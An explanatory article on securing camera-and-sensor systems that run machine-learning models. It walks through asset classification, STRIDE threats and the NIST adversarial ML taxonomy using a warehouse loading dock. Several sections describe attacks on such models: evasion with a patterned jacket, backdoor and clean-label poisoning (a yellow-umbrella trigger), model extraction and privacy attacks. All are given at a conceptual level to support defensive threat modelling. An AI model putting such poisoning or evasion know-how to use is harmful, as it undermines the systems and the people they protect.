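# Security frameworks for intelligent multi-sensor systems: assets, threats and the protection of training data

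## What is an intelligent multi-sensor system, and what does securing it involve?

An intelligent multi-sensor system combines sensors, such as cameras, microphones, thermal sensors and simple switches, with computers that run machine-learning models on the sensor data. A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The system stores the results, reports them to a person or acts on them directly, for instance by locking a door. Factories, shops, hospitals and traffic departments all use such systems, and many of the designs descend from closed-circuit television. Older analogue systems recorded to videotape, which guards had to wind through to find an incident and thieves had to get hold of to destroy the evidence. A networked camera is far more useful, but in principle anyone on the internet could reach it.

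Securing such a system means working out what in it is worth protecting, how somebody could steal, alter, expose or disable those things, and which defences are worth their cost.

A warehouse loading dock, for example, might have five sensors: two cameras covering the bay doors and the lorry lane, a thermal sensor, a microphone, and a door contact (a magnetic switch that reports whether the door is open). All five feed a server in the warehouse office, which performs *sensor fusion*, combining data or decisions from several sensors into one result. If the door contact reports an open door at three in the morning, the switch could be faulty. But if the thermal sensor also registers something at body temperature and one camera's picture contains a human shape, the server raises an alarm. Once a month, the warehouse uploads recorded footage to a cloud service, which retrains the server's model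 on it and sends back a new version.

### The IMSS framework and its authors

*Demystifying Intelligent Multimode Security Systems* (Booth, Metz and colleagues, 2023) presents one framework for protecting intelligent multi-sensor systems, the IMSS (Intelligent Multimodal Security Systems) framework. The title page has "Multimode", but the text mostly uses "Multimodal". The framework covers hardware, software and data, which can be inputs, outputs, inferences or training data.

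Apress published the book, which is now open access, and the chip maker Intel holds the copyright. All four authors, Jody Booth, Werner Metz, Anahit Tarkhanyan and Sunil Cheruvu, worked at Intel, and they recommend Intel products throughout. According to the blurb, security needs strengthening by "leveraging Intel hardware and software as the last line of defense".

Intel's commercial interest is probably not much of a worry for the list of things worth protecting, since the list favours no supplier. Its advice that protection must begin in the hardware deserves more suspicion because Intel sells hardware, though the advice may still be right. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), a survey of security for models that run outside data centres, also proposes a scheme based in hardware, and it covers technology from the rival chip designer Arm as well as Intel's.

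### From sensor to action

Booth and colleagues divide the path through such a system into sensed data, algorithms, information, decisions and actions. At the dock, a camera turns light into an image, compresses the video and sends it over the network. The server decompresses each frame and shrinks it to the size the model needs. A first model finds the regions of the frame that contain an object, and a second classifies each region as, say, a person or a forklift. The system then fuses this result with data from the other sensors and sends it to a guard's screen or to an *actuator*, a device such as a lock or a siren that acts physically, though most results lead to no action. The system also stores copies of the footage and the results, often because an insurer or a court may want them later.

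Compression matters because raw video produces so much data. By the book's calculation, a single greyscale stream of 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second produces about 27 megabytes every second, and colour triples that. Compression typically shrinks video about fiftyfold, mostly by leaving out what human eyes miss and what has not changed since the previous frame. Placing a model between the cameras and the operators is useful partly because operators struggle to stay attentive to video for more than about 20 minutes, and they catch only around half of events when watching nine streams.

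Booth and colleagues advise designers to plan this path backwards. Designers first decide what action should follow and how sure the system's owner must be before it happens, then work out what information would justify it and which sensors could supply that information. A dock that locks its doors with people inside cannot tolerate the false alarms that would be acceptable if it only rang a guard's phone, so it needs better data and probably more of it.

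### Training a model and running it

To train a vision model, people label a large collection of images, and the training software feeds them through the model one after another. Whenever the model's output differs from the label, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. A practical vision model needs tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Running the trained model takes much less computation. The model processes new data with its parameters fixed and produces an inference, which is a conclusion such as "person at door 2".

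A trained model can only sort inputs into the categories in its training data. Booth and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise humans, strawberries and bicycles that receives a picture of a refrigerator. It will still produce a score for each category. The scores should be low, but they are not probabilities, and an operator who looks only at the highest one will misclassify the refrigerator, for example as a bicycle.

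For security, training and running the model differ mainly in how many answers an attacker can affect. Tampered training data can affect every answer until the model is retrained on clean data, whereas an input altered while the model is running can spoil the answers that depend on it. The dock's monthly schedule links the two steps, because March's camera recordings help set the parameters for April.

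### Where the computing happens

The computing can happen on the device, on a server at the site, or in the cloud. The first two make up "the edge". *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, counts a model as running at the edge when a device or a nearby server produces the result without contacting the cloud.

Speed is one reason to compute on the device. To read a number plate, a camera has to find the plate, track it until it is large enough to read and capture a sharp image before the lorry leaves the frame. Sending the video to a server and waiting for a reply may take too long. But a camera has little power available. The cheapest standard for powering cameras through their network cable supplies 13 watts, of which about 10 reach the electronics. An on-site server can draw more power, and it is the natural place for fusion, since neither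 dock camera has the thermal sensor's data. The cloud has the most computing power and suits training best, but the footage has to be moved there.

Booth and colleagues combine the places and the two steps into four data flows. They divide the third and fourth by whether the work happens on the device or the on-site server.

| Flow | What leaves the site | What arrives | At the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
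| Cloud training on data from the edge | Footage for training | A new model, once trained | The monthly retraining |
| Running the model in the cloud | Raw sensor data | Inferences | Not in use |
| Running the model at the edge | Nothing, or only the results | A model trained in the cloud | Everyday alarms |
| Federated training (the model travels to the data) | Model updates only | A shared model | Not in use |

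Keeping data at the edge helps privacy, because footage that never leaves the building cannot leak from someone else's data centre, but it can put the model at greater risk. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that models on edge devices are more vulnerable to tampering and theft than models behind the many layers of security in a well-resourced data centre. Oesch's team works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and, unlike Intel, does not sell chips. *Trustworthy Edge AI* adds that edge devices often lack the resources for heavy security computations, so designers have to trade protection against speed and energy use. At the dock, the on-site server keeps most footage off the internet, but it also holds the model and is small enough for someone with access to the building to carry away.

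### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and mitigations

An *asset* is anything whose theft, alteration, exposure or loss would harm its owner or the people it describes. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat* in its glossary as a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service (making a system unusable). A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a *mitigation* is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

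Suppose a rival firm wants to learn the warehouse's delivery schedule from its camera footage. The footage is the asset, the rival's snooping is the threat, and a camera that still has its factory password is the vulnerability. Changing the password is the mitigation, but the rival will still want the schedule. The distinction between threats and vulnerabilities is useful because an operator can usually fix vulnerabilities but can rarely eliminate threats.

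Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the data. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the data or the software without authorisation, and *availability* means that the system works when somebody needs it. A stranger who watches the dock's video breaches confidentiality. A thief who changes the time stamp on a recording breaches integrity, and one who cuts the server's power breaches availability. Protecting one property can weaken another. For example, a second copy of the footage keeps it available if a disk fails, but confidentiality then depends on securing both copies.

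### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Three mathematical tools do much of the work for confidentiality and integrity.

*Encryption* scrambles readable data into ciphertext, which only somebody with the right key can turn back. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble the data. In public-key encryption, anyone may use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. The algorithms are usually public knowledge, so security depends on keeping the key secret and on the algorithm having no flaw. A longer key also takes longer to find by trying every possible value. A 56-bit symmetric key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would test them all in 20 hours. For a 128-bit key, with 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, the same machine would need around ten billion billion years.

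A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody should be able to construct a second file with the same hash. If the dock's server stores a hash of every recording, an investigator can later recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. This alone does not stop a forger who alters the recording and also replaces the stored hash.

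A *digital signature* closes that gap. The signer computes the hash and transforms it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. The dock's server should check for one before it loads each month's new model. A signature cannot show that the content was true or harmless. For example, a camera's signature is valid even if the footage shows a photograph that somebody held up to the lens.

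Encryption leaves a gap because, in an ordinary system, the server must decrypt the video before it can run the model. In the video recorder that Booth and colleagues describe, the stream arrives encrypted. The processor decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the stream again with a different key before sending it to the disk. If the disk did this last encryption instead, a thief who stole the disk still couldn't read the video, but an intruder who tapped the wires between the processor and the disk could.

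### Who is involved, and who pays

At least five parties have a stake in the dock's system. The sensor maker builds the cameras, and the model developer trains the model. An integrator chooses the parts, connects them and sets the passwords. The operator, here the warehouse company, runs the system day to day. The fifth party is the people the system records, including drivers, dock workers and occasional visitors.

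Booth and colleagues take their list of stakeholders from a 2020 technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its seven entries include data sources, developers, users and testing agencies. A driver who passes the camera has no separate entry, though they might count as a "data source" once their image is in the training footage. The omission is a little odd, since Booth and colleagues define stakeholders to include everyone a system affects, even indirectly.

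These parties do not share the costs of security in proportion to what they gain from it. Economists call this mismatch an externality, and Booth and colleagues count it among the hardest problems in the field. Suppose a chip that guards cryptographic keys adds three dollars to the cost of a camera. The sensor maker spends $300,000 to put it in a hundred thousand cameras. The model developer benefits because the model is harder to copy, and the warehouse and its drivers benefit because the footage is harder to steal. The sensor maker earns nothing from these benefits unless customers will pay extra for the chip, and customers who compare cameras on price and picture quality may never learn which ones have it.

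Makers and operators do face some pressure in the other direction, since both risk their reputations when private recordings get out. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue, which gives the warehouse a solid financial reason to protect recordings of its drivers' faces. But the warehouse would normally pay such a fine because it handles the drivers' data. The GDPR merely encourages firms that only make the equipment to design with data protection in mind.

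## What counts as an asset in such a system?

The warehouse and its suppliers need a list of what to protect before they can argue about who pays for security. An inventory of equipment alone would omit the pictures of drivers' faces, which earn the warehouse nothing but could bring it a fine if they leaked. Booth and colleagues also count functions as assets. Nobody can steal a siren's function, but people who rely on the siren may get hurt if it fails.

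### Three classes and four kinds of data

Booth and colleagues sort assets into three classes. *Foundational assets* are the parts that all other protection depends on, such as processors, cryptographic keys, device identities, the operating system and the network. *Application assets* are the analytics programs, including the trained models. *Data assets* are the data these programs work on.

The fullest version of the framework divides data assets into four categories. *Inputs* are the event and sensor data that enter the deployed system, such as the door contact's signal and the cameras' pictures. *Outputs* are the processed events and processed sensor data that the system stores or passes on, such as a compressed video clip. The other two categories are *inferences*, such as "person at door 2", and *training data*. Outputs and inferences can be hard to separate. If the server draws a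 box around a person and saves the clip, for example, the file contains both. Booth and colleagues sometimes use "output" for both.

Assets fall into three classes based on ownership. Hardware makers and operating-system vendors supply the foundations, the developer owns the application, and the operator usually owns the data. Where privacy law gives the people recorded a say in how the recordings are used, the operator is more of a custodian than an owner.

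The warehouse and the developer should each hold the keys to their own assets. The model has to read the dock's footage, but the developer does not need the key to the footage archive, and the warehouse does not need the key to the model. Even then, the warehouse has to trust the developer, because an operator can hardly check that an analytics program never sends footage back to the developer. Checking is harder still if the program routinely sends the developer performance reports, so Booth and colleagues want such reporting to be optional and under the user's control.

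Other things depend on every foundational asset, and this describes the class better than ownership does. The class includes both the server, which the warehouse owns once it has bought it, and the public internet, which has no single owner. Booth and colleagues picture a system as a stack, with transistors at the bottom and data and applications at the top. The lower layers are harder to change, but whoever controls one of them can attack everything above it. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can read the footage and copy the model, but a thief who copies the footage gains no control over the server.

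### What an asset is worth

The value of an asset limits how much it makes sense to spend protecting it. Booth and colleagues value data by what it cost to gather and produce, and by what someone gains from using it. They attribute much of an application's value to the cost of training. Developers have to collect examples, sometimes pay for permission to use them, and label them. Training and tuning can then take hundreds of hours of server time and still not produce a good model.

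They estimate that marking five attributes in a picture of a car might take 20 seconds. At that rate, labelling 100,000 pictures would take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks for one person. Images from an MRI scanner take nearly seven minutes each, so labelling the same number would take up to 11,700 hours, almost six years of full-time work.

They then estimate, on weaker grounds, that the MRI collection could cost 400 times as much as a simple one that needs no expertise. But seven minutes is only 21 times as long as 20 seconds. For labour alone to account for the rest, the specialist would have to earn about 19 times as much per hour as the other labeller. That is possible for a senior radiologist and a poorly paid online worker, but 400 looks more like the top of the range than a typical figure.

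The cost of producing data can also be a poor guide to the harm the data could do. Booth and colleagues note that databases of driving licences already match photographs to names and addresses, and that a government may let developers train on them for free. Such a database costs the developer very little, but a leak could harm everyone in it.

Booth and colleagues value outputs above inputs because analysis adds knowledge, and they warn that the results may be more sensitive than the video. The rival firm that wants the warehouse's delivery schedule could read it straight from a stolen table of arrival times, whereas with a month of stolen video it would still have to work out when each lorry arrived. Results are also easier to steal because they take up less space. At the data rates that Booth and colleagues assume, two cameras produce about 3.2 terabytes of compressed video in 30 days.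 *Feature vectors*, which are lists of numbers that summarise an object's appearance, would take up only about 80 gigabytes, even if every frame contained an object.

This ranking makes sense for theft, but it reverses for loss. The warehouse could replace lost inferences by running the model on the footage again. If it lost the footage, which its insurer would probably want, it could not reconstruct it from inferences such as "person at door 2".

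### Where training data belongs

Booth and colleagues are inconsistent about whether training data is a data asset. In chapter 4, where they define the asset classes, they list inputs, outputs and inferences as the data assets. They mention training data only under application assets, as part of what a model costs to build. In chapter 5 they add training data as a fourth data asset, although they introduce the list with "As it was mentioned earlier".

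Whether training data is classed as part of the application or as a data asset affects who has to protect it. If it belongs to the application, it is the developer's investment, and the developer guards it much like a trade secret, so the warehouse would have little to do. If it is a data asset, the operator may own it or hold it for somebody else, and the people in the recordings may have rights over it.

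Each description fits part of the dock's training data. The developer probably trained the first version of the model on its own collection, before the warehouse bought the system. The monthly uploads, however, show the warehouse's drivers, and the warehouse chose to send that footage. The model therefore depends on two data sets with different owners. Booth and colleagues also divide the responsibility, placing the risk of leaks mainly on the developer but expecting the operator to make sure that the training data is legal and ethical to use. Unless a contract specifies who protects the uploaded footage, the warehouse and the cloud service could each assume that the other is doing it.

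Training data also belongs in its own category because a model's behaviour comes from its examples. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any such system. All three work at Intel, so the company's own researchers now support the chapter 5 list. Google's *SAIF risk map components* likewise adds data, training and model development to the code, infrastructure and applications that security teams already protect. Chapter 5 has the better list, because an operator who used the one in chapter 4 could overlook the training data.

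### How other lists divide a system

Other lists divide a system by component, stage of development or technical layer, and they differ from the IMSS framework on some fairly basic items.

A system's inferences are assets, but the ISO and IEC table of assets that Booth and colleagues reproduce has no entry for them, although it includes the data for training, testing and operating a system. A log of everyone who used the dock would count, at best, as part of a "product or service". The table also has a column of less tangible assets: reputation, time, skills and autonomy. A guard woken by false alarms three times a week loses time, and a driver profiled by the system loses some autonomy. Encryption cannot prevent these losses, but the column at least covers people who own no part of the system.

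The lists also differ on cryptographic keys. Booth and colleagues treat keys as foundational because so much else depends on them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets by technical layer and puts keys at the data level, with datasets, models and source code. Its storage level contains the databases and files that hold those datasets. Listing both helps an administrator, who has to secure the database as well as its contents, but it does not show who owns them.

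Some asset lists include activities as well as things. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020) looked for risks in each part of a generic machine-learning system. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* lists the nine parts, which include assembling a dataset and evaluating a model. A list of files would miss these activities. If the cloud service retrained the dock's model only on daytime footage, the model could fail at night even though every file was intact. The institute meant its analysis as a baseline and expects engineers to examine their own system's design as well.

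Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* covers development in far more detail. Their method adapts STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, and lists seven data assets, five of which are for building or testing the model. When they tried the method on a renewable-energy company that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, they distinguished nine data flows. Stored inferences needed control over who could use them, while inferences streamed live needed proof of where they came from.

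However, Mauri and Damiani do not list confidentiality as a requirement for any of the nine flows, or for labelled data in general. That may suit readings from a power station, but the training footage from the dock shows people, and confidentiality is the property that matters most to the drivers.

| List | Basis of the division | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Ownership, at least in principle | Foundational, application and data assets; the data are inputs, outputs, inferences and (in chapter 5) training data |
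| ISO and IEC | Tangible or less tangible | Training data, trained model, product or service, test data, operating data, computing resources and software; reputation, time, skills, autonomy |
| Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | Components of a generic system | Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm, outputs |
| Mauri and Damiani (data only) | Stages of a model's life | Requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data, held-out test cases, inferences |
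| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | What an attacker might read or change | Inputs, outputs, output details, datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, validation or monitoring results, hyperparameters |
| Foundjem and colleagues | Technical layers | Data, software, storage, system, network |

Augmented data, in Mauri and Damiani's list, means extra examples that developers make by altering or imitating existing ones.

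### What the four categories hide

Labels are formally part of the training data, but they often come from a different person and place than the rest of it. At the energy company that Mauri and Damiani studied, devices at the power stations sign the sensor readings, so the company can detect altered ones. The company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the devices' signatures do not cover them, and somebody could swap the labels without invalidating any signature. The dock would have the same weakness if its cameras signed the footage and the cloud service then labelled the people and forklifts in it.

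*Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose themselves, such as the number of layers in a model or how strongly each error changes its parameters. They presumably belong with the application assets, but Booth and colleagues do not list them there. Settings that control the system after deployment deserve protection too. Suppose the dock's server raises an alarm when the score for "person" passes 0.8. Anyone who can raise that threshold to 0.99 can prevent many alarms without altering the model or the footage.

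The confidence score is also easy to overlook, because the inference category does not separate it from the answer, such as "person". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list such details separately because many attacks on models cannot work from the answer alone. A guard needs to know that somebody is at door 2, but the score of 0.97 could stay inside the server.

Developers validate a model before they release it and monitor it afterwards, and both activities produce assets that don't fit the four categories. Suppose the cloud service releases a new model only if it detects at least 95 of the 100 people in some test footage. Somebody who lowered that threshold to 60 could get a bad model onto the dock's server even if all the training data was clean. The test data needs protection as well. Mauri and Damiani warn that altering one item in the validation data may be enough to stop training too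 early. Monitoring results are also sensitive, because they can reveal the model's weaknesses. A report that the model misses people in dark coats when it rains helps the developer fix the fault, but a burglar could use it to avoid detection.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the clearest account of these items, but their examples of validation criteria are the same as their examples of inputs, presumably by mistake. They later describe the criteria more sensibly, as rules and thresholds for data quality and model performance.

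Booth and colleagues discuss some of the missing items elsewhere. They tell developers to keep a reference set out of training for testing the model, and they want logs to be secure. Chapter 3 also has a category, descriptive metadata, for time stamps, camera locations and file formats. This metadata typically takes up less than 1–2% as much space as the footage, but a false time stamp could make a recording useless as evidence. They say that it contains no personal information, which seems doubtful because the time and place of a recording can help to show where a particular driver was.

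A longer list of assets takes more work to use. Booth and colleagues check assets against the six STRIDE threats, which makes 24 combinations for four data categories. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types of asset and nine things an attacker might be able to do to each, which makes 72. For a site with five sensors, the four categories and a short note of the extras are probably enough.

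### The loading dock, item by item

The table below applies the chapter 5 version of the framework to the dock. Some items fit only loosely, and a few have no clear place.

| Item | Class or category | Who owns it or has a say over it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, microphone, thermal sensor, door contact | Foundational | The warehouse, though the makers decide what protection to build in |
| Server hardware, firmware and operating system | Foundational | The warehouse and its suppliers |
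| Keys, passwords and device identities | Foundational | The owner of whatever they protect |
| Site network and internet connection | Foundational | The warehouse and its internet provider |
| Locks and siren | No clear place; closest to foundational | The warehouse |
| Analytics software and trained model | Application | The developer |
| Training settings and alarm threshold | Application, by implication | The developer for training, the warehouse for the threshold |
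| Live video, sound, heat readings and door signals | Input | The warehouse and the people recorded |
| Stored footage | Output | The warehouse and the people recorded |
| Time stamps and camera locations | No category of their own; they travel with the footage | The warehouse |
| "Person at door 2" and its score | Inference | The warehouse and the person concerned |
| Alarms and lock commands | Output that carries an inference | The warehouse |
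| Uploaded footage and its labels | Training data | The warehouse, the cloud service and the people recorded |
| The developer's original examples | Training data | The developer and any people in them |
| Test footage, pass marks and accuracy reports | No clear place | Whoever tests the model |

### Items that change category

The table shows the dock at one moment, but data can move from one category to another. Suppose a dock camera records a frame on 3 March and sends it to the server, where it is an input. Once the server has compressed and saved the frame, the saved copy is an output. (In chapter 3, Booth and colleagues would still call it sensed data, because they hold that processing changes only how the information is represented. That seems wrong for compression that discards detail.) At the end of the month, the warehouse uploads the frame, the cloud service labels it, and it becomes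 training data.

The warehouse operator cannot know on 3 March which frames will end up in the training set. Two cameras at 30 frames a second record about 156 million frames in 30 days. If the cloud service picks 10,000 of them, roughly one frame in 15,000 will be used to train the next model. The operator therefore has to protect the integrity of all the footage from the moment of recording, as if it were all training data.

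The copies also need separate treatment. Booth and colleagues suggest that some systems may need different keys for operating data and training data, to keep the two isolated. And if the warehouse erases its footage after 30 days, the frame of 3 March will still exist in the cloud unless the service also erases its copy.

An alarm changes category when it passes from one system to another. Suppose the warehouse company has twenty sites, and a model at head office uses their alarms to decide where to send guards. An alarm from the dock is then an output of the dock's server and an input to the head-office model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise analysts to look for such handovers, because an attacker who controls one system's output gains some, but weaker, control over the next system. Somebody who can rewrite the dock's alarms at will can influence the head-office model's decisions but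 not dictate them.

A false alarm can still do more harm as it moves through the system. At the dock it alerts one guard, but at head office it might draw guards away from a site that needs them. An asset list should therefore record which model each item is an input to or an output of. The same alarm can also become training data if the guard marks it as false and the cloud service uses that mark as a label.

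A *face template* is the hardest of these items to classify. It is a list of numbers that a face-recognition model computes from a picture, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Suppose the warehouse enrols 40 workers so the dock's alarm will ignore them. Each new template is an output, since it is sensor data that a model has processed. It is not quite an inference, because the system draws no conclusion until the server compares the template with a new face and finds a match. During that comparison the stored template acts as an input, although no sensor has just supplied it. It is not training data either, because comparing faces doesn't change the model's parameters. It fits better in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' list, which counts encoded data of this kind as part of a dataset and doesn't limit datasets to training.

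If a match also unlocks a door, the template serves as a password, which would make it closer to a foundational asset. Unlike a password, a face is very hard to change after someone steals the template. If each template takes 512 bytes, the size that Booth and colleagues assume for a feature vector, all 40 would fit into about 20 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs. The warehouse should protect the template file as carefully as its keys, even though it looks like a minor by-product of the video.

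## What kinds of threat does each asset face?

A thief could copy the file of 40 face templates, a vandal could delete it, and a burglar with access to the server could add their own face so that the alarm ignores them. Each of these threats needs a different defence, so an analyst has to go through the possible threats to each asset. The IMSS framework does this with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

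### STRIDE at the loading dock

*Spoofing* means pretending to be somebody or something else. A burglar could plug a small computer into the site network and have it impersonate the door contact, reporting "closed" while the door is open. *Tampering* means altering data, software or settings without permission. An intruder might replace twenty minutes of stored footage with footage from a quiet night.

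*Repudiation*, probably the least familiar of the six, means that somebody denies having done something and nobody can prove otherwise. Suppose a guard dismisses a genuine alarm and later denies it. If all the guards share one login, the server's log shows only that one of them dismissed the alarm.

*Information disclosure* means that data reaches people who should not have it, such as when the rival firm obtains the table of lorry arrivals. A *denial of service* could be a flood of network traffic that delays the server's alarms until they are too late. *Elevation of privilege* means gaining more rights than an account should have. A contractor whose account can only show live video might exploit a flaw in the server's operating system to gain administrator rights, which would allow almost every other threat on the list.

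Tampering violates integrity, information disclosure violates confidentiality, and denial of service violates availability. Spoofing violates *authenticity*, the assurance that a person or device is what it claims to be. Repudiation violates *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did what, and elevation of privilege violates *authorisation*, the rules about who may do what.

### Attacks that break no rule

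A burglar could walk up to the dock in a jacket with a printed pattern that makes the model classify the wearer as a forklift. No alarm would sound, even though the camera is genuine and records the scene accurately, nobody alters the frame on its way to the server, and the server runs exactly the model that the developer supplied. Passwords and signatures, the usual defences against spoofing, would not detect this attack, although an analyst could stretch the word "spoofing" to cover it.

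An attacker can also steal a model through permitted use. A competitor of the model's developer could buy the same system, show it a very large number of pictures, as any paying customer is entitled to do, and record its answers. MISP, an open project for sharing information about threats, reproduces a description of the next step, in which the attacker uses the recorded answers as labels to train a copy of the model. The attacker can also use the copy to prepare other attacks, for example by testing patterns for the jacket on it at home.

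Even the training data is exposed, because the warehouse uploads footage of whatever happens in front of its cameras. Anyone who regularly walks past them can influence the next model without breaking into anything.

Attackers often combine these attacks with ordinary break-ins. For example, a burglar who steals the dock's server can study the model's parameters to design a better jacket.

### Sorting the attacks by goal and stage

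The standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report separates predictive systems, which classify or estimate things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. For predictive models, such as the dock's, it distinguishes three attacker goals, which correspond roughly to availability, integrity and confidentiality, and two stages at which an attacker can act.

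| Attacker's goal | While the model is in training | Once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Poisoning that makes the model generally useless | Energy-latency attacks |
| Integrity violation | Targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning | Evasion |
| Privacy compromise | Not covered | Membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference, property inference, model extraction |

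*Evasion* means altering an input, or the scene itself, so that a trained model gives a wrong result, as with the jacket. An *energy-latency attack* uses inputs that make the model do far more computing than usual, which delays its answers. A camera that runs its own model on about 10 watts has little power to spare for the extra computing.

*Poisoning* means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker may want to ruin the model or, in targeted poisoning, to change its answer in a few chosen cases. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If an attacker added training pictures in which people with yellow umbrellas were labelled "forklift", the model could later classify a burglar carrying a yellow umbrella as a forklift. Backdoor poisoning is unusual because the attacker has to control both some of the training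 data and an input to the finished model. In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the parameters directly. This is mainly a danger in federated learning, where many sites send in updates, and when a supplier delivers a model that has already been corrupted.

Vassilev and colleagues also separate attackers who control the labels from those who do not. Poisoning without control of the labels is called *clean-label* poisoning. A passer-by at the dock would have to use this kind of attack, because they can choose what the camera records but the cloud service assigns the labels.

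Privacy attacks all work by studying how the finished model behaves. *Membership inference* means working out whether a record, such as a picture of one particular driver, was in the training data. *Model inversion*, which Vassilev and colleagues call data reconstruction, means reconstructing features of the training data, such as the driver's face. *Attribute inference* reveals a sensitive detail about one record. *Property inference* reveals something about the whole collection, such as how much of it came from the night shift. *Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, as the developer's competitor did. This attack targets the model rather than the training data, but Vassilev and colleagues say that the field has come to call it a privacy attack too.

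Training data is still at risk during training, even though that cell in the table is empty. Somebody could steal the footage from the cloud service's disks, but Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary attacks on computers to general security guides. The warehouse therefore needs STRIDE, or something like it, as well as this taxonomy.

The threat also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box* attacks lie between the two. The burglar who steals the dock's server goes from black-box to at least grey-box knowledge, because the server holds the model but not necessarily the training data.

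The taxonomy applies to any type of data, but until recently most of the research behind it tested one type at a time. Thermal pictures count as images, and researchers have also attacked audio systems. An attack that works on a camera's model may still fail at a dock that checks the model's result against a door contact.

The 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on *agentic* systems, which choose and carry out actions with little human supervision. Its abstract is almost the same as the 2025 edition's, except that it replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", for Super Intelligence. The 2025 edition is probably still more useful for a model that distinguishes people from forklifts.

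### Risks without an attacker

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which divided a generic system into nine parts, also ranked ten risks. The first two, adversarial examples and data poisoning, match NIST's evasion and poisoning. The third is manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use, and the fourth is a flaw that a new model inherits from the older model it builds on. The fifth and sixth concern the confidentiality and trustworthiness of data.

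Reproducibility and overfitting are the seventh and eighth risks, and both can arise without an attacker. If developers cannot reproduce a result, they cannot tell whether a change improved the model. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples instead of learning a general pattern, so it does badly on new ones. The last two risks are damage to data while it is being converted into a form the model can use, and interference with the model's output before it reaches anyone.

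Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude flaws that nobody exploits. That makes sense for a taxonomy of attacks, but the warehouse's operators will want to know about unexploited flaws too. A model that misses people in the rain is a problem even if no burglar knows about it.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In 2020, Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and several other companies produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to show defenders how someone would carry out an attack such as evasion. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The matrix had seven columns for *tactics*, an attacker's intermediate aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access and model evasion. Under each tactic it listed *techniques*, the ways of achieving that aim.

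The IMSS book uses this version, which was already out of date when the book appeared in 2023. MITRE (2021) had launched a much larger successor, ATLAS, in June 2021, with 16 tactics (14 of them from ATT&CK), 30 techniques and 13 case studies.

CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a training site for security analysts, describes the two tactics that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker has to the model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model on which to develop an evasion. The burglar with the jacket would use both tactics. They would first find out which system the warehouse uses and get access to one like it. Then they would train a copy, test patterns on it, print the best one and go to the dock.

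ATLAS has grown quickly. By September 2025, it contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (more specific variants) and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 2026 totals of 57 case studies, 35 mitigations and "170 techniques", a figure that must include sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so these figures will become outdated.

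In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), Cunningham and Dotter name language models and agentic AI as a major area of expansion. The dock uses neither, so it is not several times more exposed than it was in 2021. They also describe a filter for sorting techniques by maturity, the strength of the evidence that they work. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, and a small operator could reasonably leave feasible techniques until last.

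### Nine things an attacker might be able to do

Checking some 170 ATLAS entries against the fifteen items on the dock's asset list would take 2,550 comparisons, most of them pointless. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues raise a related objection to this method, that the analyst has to re-examine the whole product for each new attack. They start from vulnerabilities instead. For each one, the analyst records what it would let an attacker do to each asset, and can then look up which attacks that makes possible.

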